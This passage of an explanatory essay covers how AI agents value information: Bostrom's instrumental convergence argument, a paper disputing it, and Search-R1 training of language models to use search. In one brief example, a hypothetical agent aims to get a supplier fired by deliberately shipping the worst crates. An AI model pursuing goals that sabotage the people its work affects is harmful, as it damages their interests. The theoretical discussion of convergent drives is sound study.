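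They also defend a consistency rule. If you expect that identifying the unknown possibility will, on average, make you less confident of sunshine, you should already be less confident. An agent that follows this rule can't ignore its own forecasts, but it needs some other basis for making them.

An agent can prepare for unknown possibilities only in a rough, general way, and how well it does so depends on its record of past surprises. An AI has an advantage here because it can draw on people's accounts of things going wrong. But if it never hears about some accidents, such as a person slipping in a lobby, it will underestimate how often surprises happen and make too little allowance for them. Steele and Stefánsson accept that an agent that doesn't suspect it is missing anything will make no allowance at all.

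### Useful for almost any goal

This holds whatever the agent wants. The ripeness report would help an agent trying to make money, one trying to feed a school, or one trying to get the supplier fired by shipping the worst crates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that advanced AIs with very different final goals will tend to value many kinds of information, because it leads to better decisions, which help with almost any goal.

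Bostrom lists many exceptions. Knowledge that will never affect a decision is worthless to an agent that doesn't value it for its own sake. An agent with a reliable expert on hand may not need to know much itself, and acquiring knowledge may use more resources than it brings in. Some agents have goals that involve staying ignorant, or do better because others can see that they don't know something. His example of a creature that no longer needs intelligence is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

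The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* disputes the prediction, arguing that if we picked an agent's desires at random, we shouldn't give better than even odds that it would choose to improve its own mind. This fairly challenges the idea that nearly every agent would set out to become smarter. It has less force against the claim that an agent would take an easy look into a crate, because Good's theorem holds whatever the agent's desires are. But the theorem shows only that free evidence won't hurt on average, and an agent with desires picked at random might not care about fruit.

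### Learning to look things up

A model can also acquire the habit of seeking information without working out what the information is worth. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained language models to use a search engine by rewarding them only for correct final answers. The training went like this:

1. The model gets a question and instructions saying that it can search if it finds it lacks some knowledge.
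2. It writes out some reasoning and, if it writes a query between two special markers, software runs the search and pastes in the results.
3. It carries on, searching again if need be, until it gives an answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.
4. It gets a reward if the answer matches the known one, and training makes whatever it wrote along the way more likely in future.

Nobody showed the models examples of good searches. Across seven sets of questions, a model with 7 billion weights did 41% better than comparison methods that retrieved text without this training, and a model with 3 billion did 20% better. Rewarding right answers encourages a model to guess when it has nothing to consult, but to look things up when it has a search engine.

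Researchers disagree about how well this teaches a model to search. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) found that adding a reward for retrieving relevant text made the final model worse, and concluded that rewarding the answer was enough. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) questions that assumption. One reason for doubt is that a model may search badly but answer correctly from memory, and training then reinforces the bad search too.

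The reward also didn't penalize searching, and the instructions allowed the model unlimited searches. This kind of training does little to teach a model when a search isn't worth making, which may partly explain why agents call tools so indiscriminately.

Good's theorem and Bostrom's prediction apply only to goal-directed agents, which prefer some outcomes to others and act accordingly. A model can also check things without such goals, out of trained habit or because of a fixed instruction like the one that made Claudius check prices before quoting them. The difference would probably show up in unfamiliar situations. A model that has learned to search the web for answers to quiz questions may search the web for the state of a particular crate, find nothing and guess. An agent that wants the shipment to go well, and isn't already too sure that it will, has a reason to try anything that might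 reveal the crate's state, such as phoning the warehouse.
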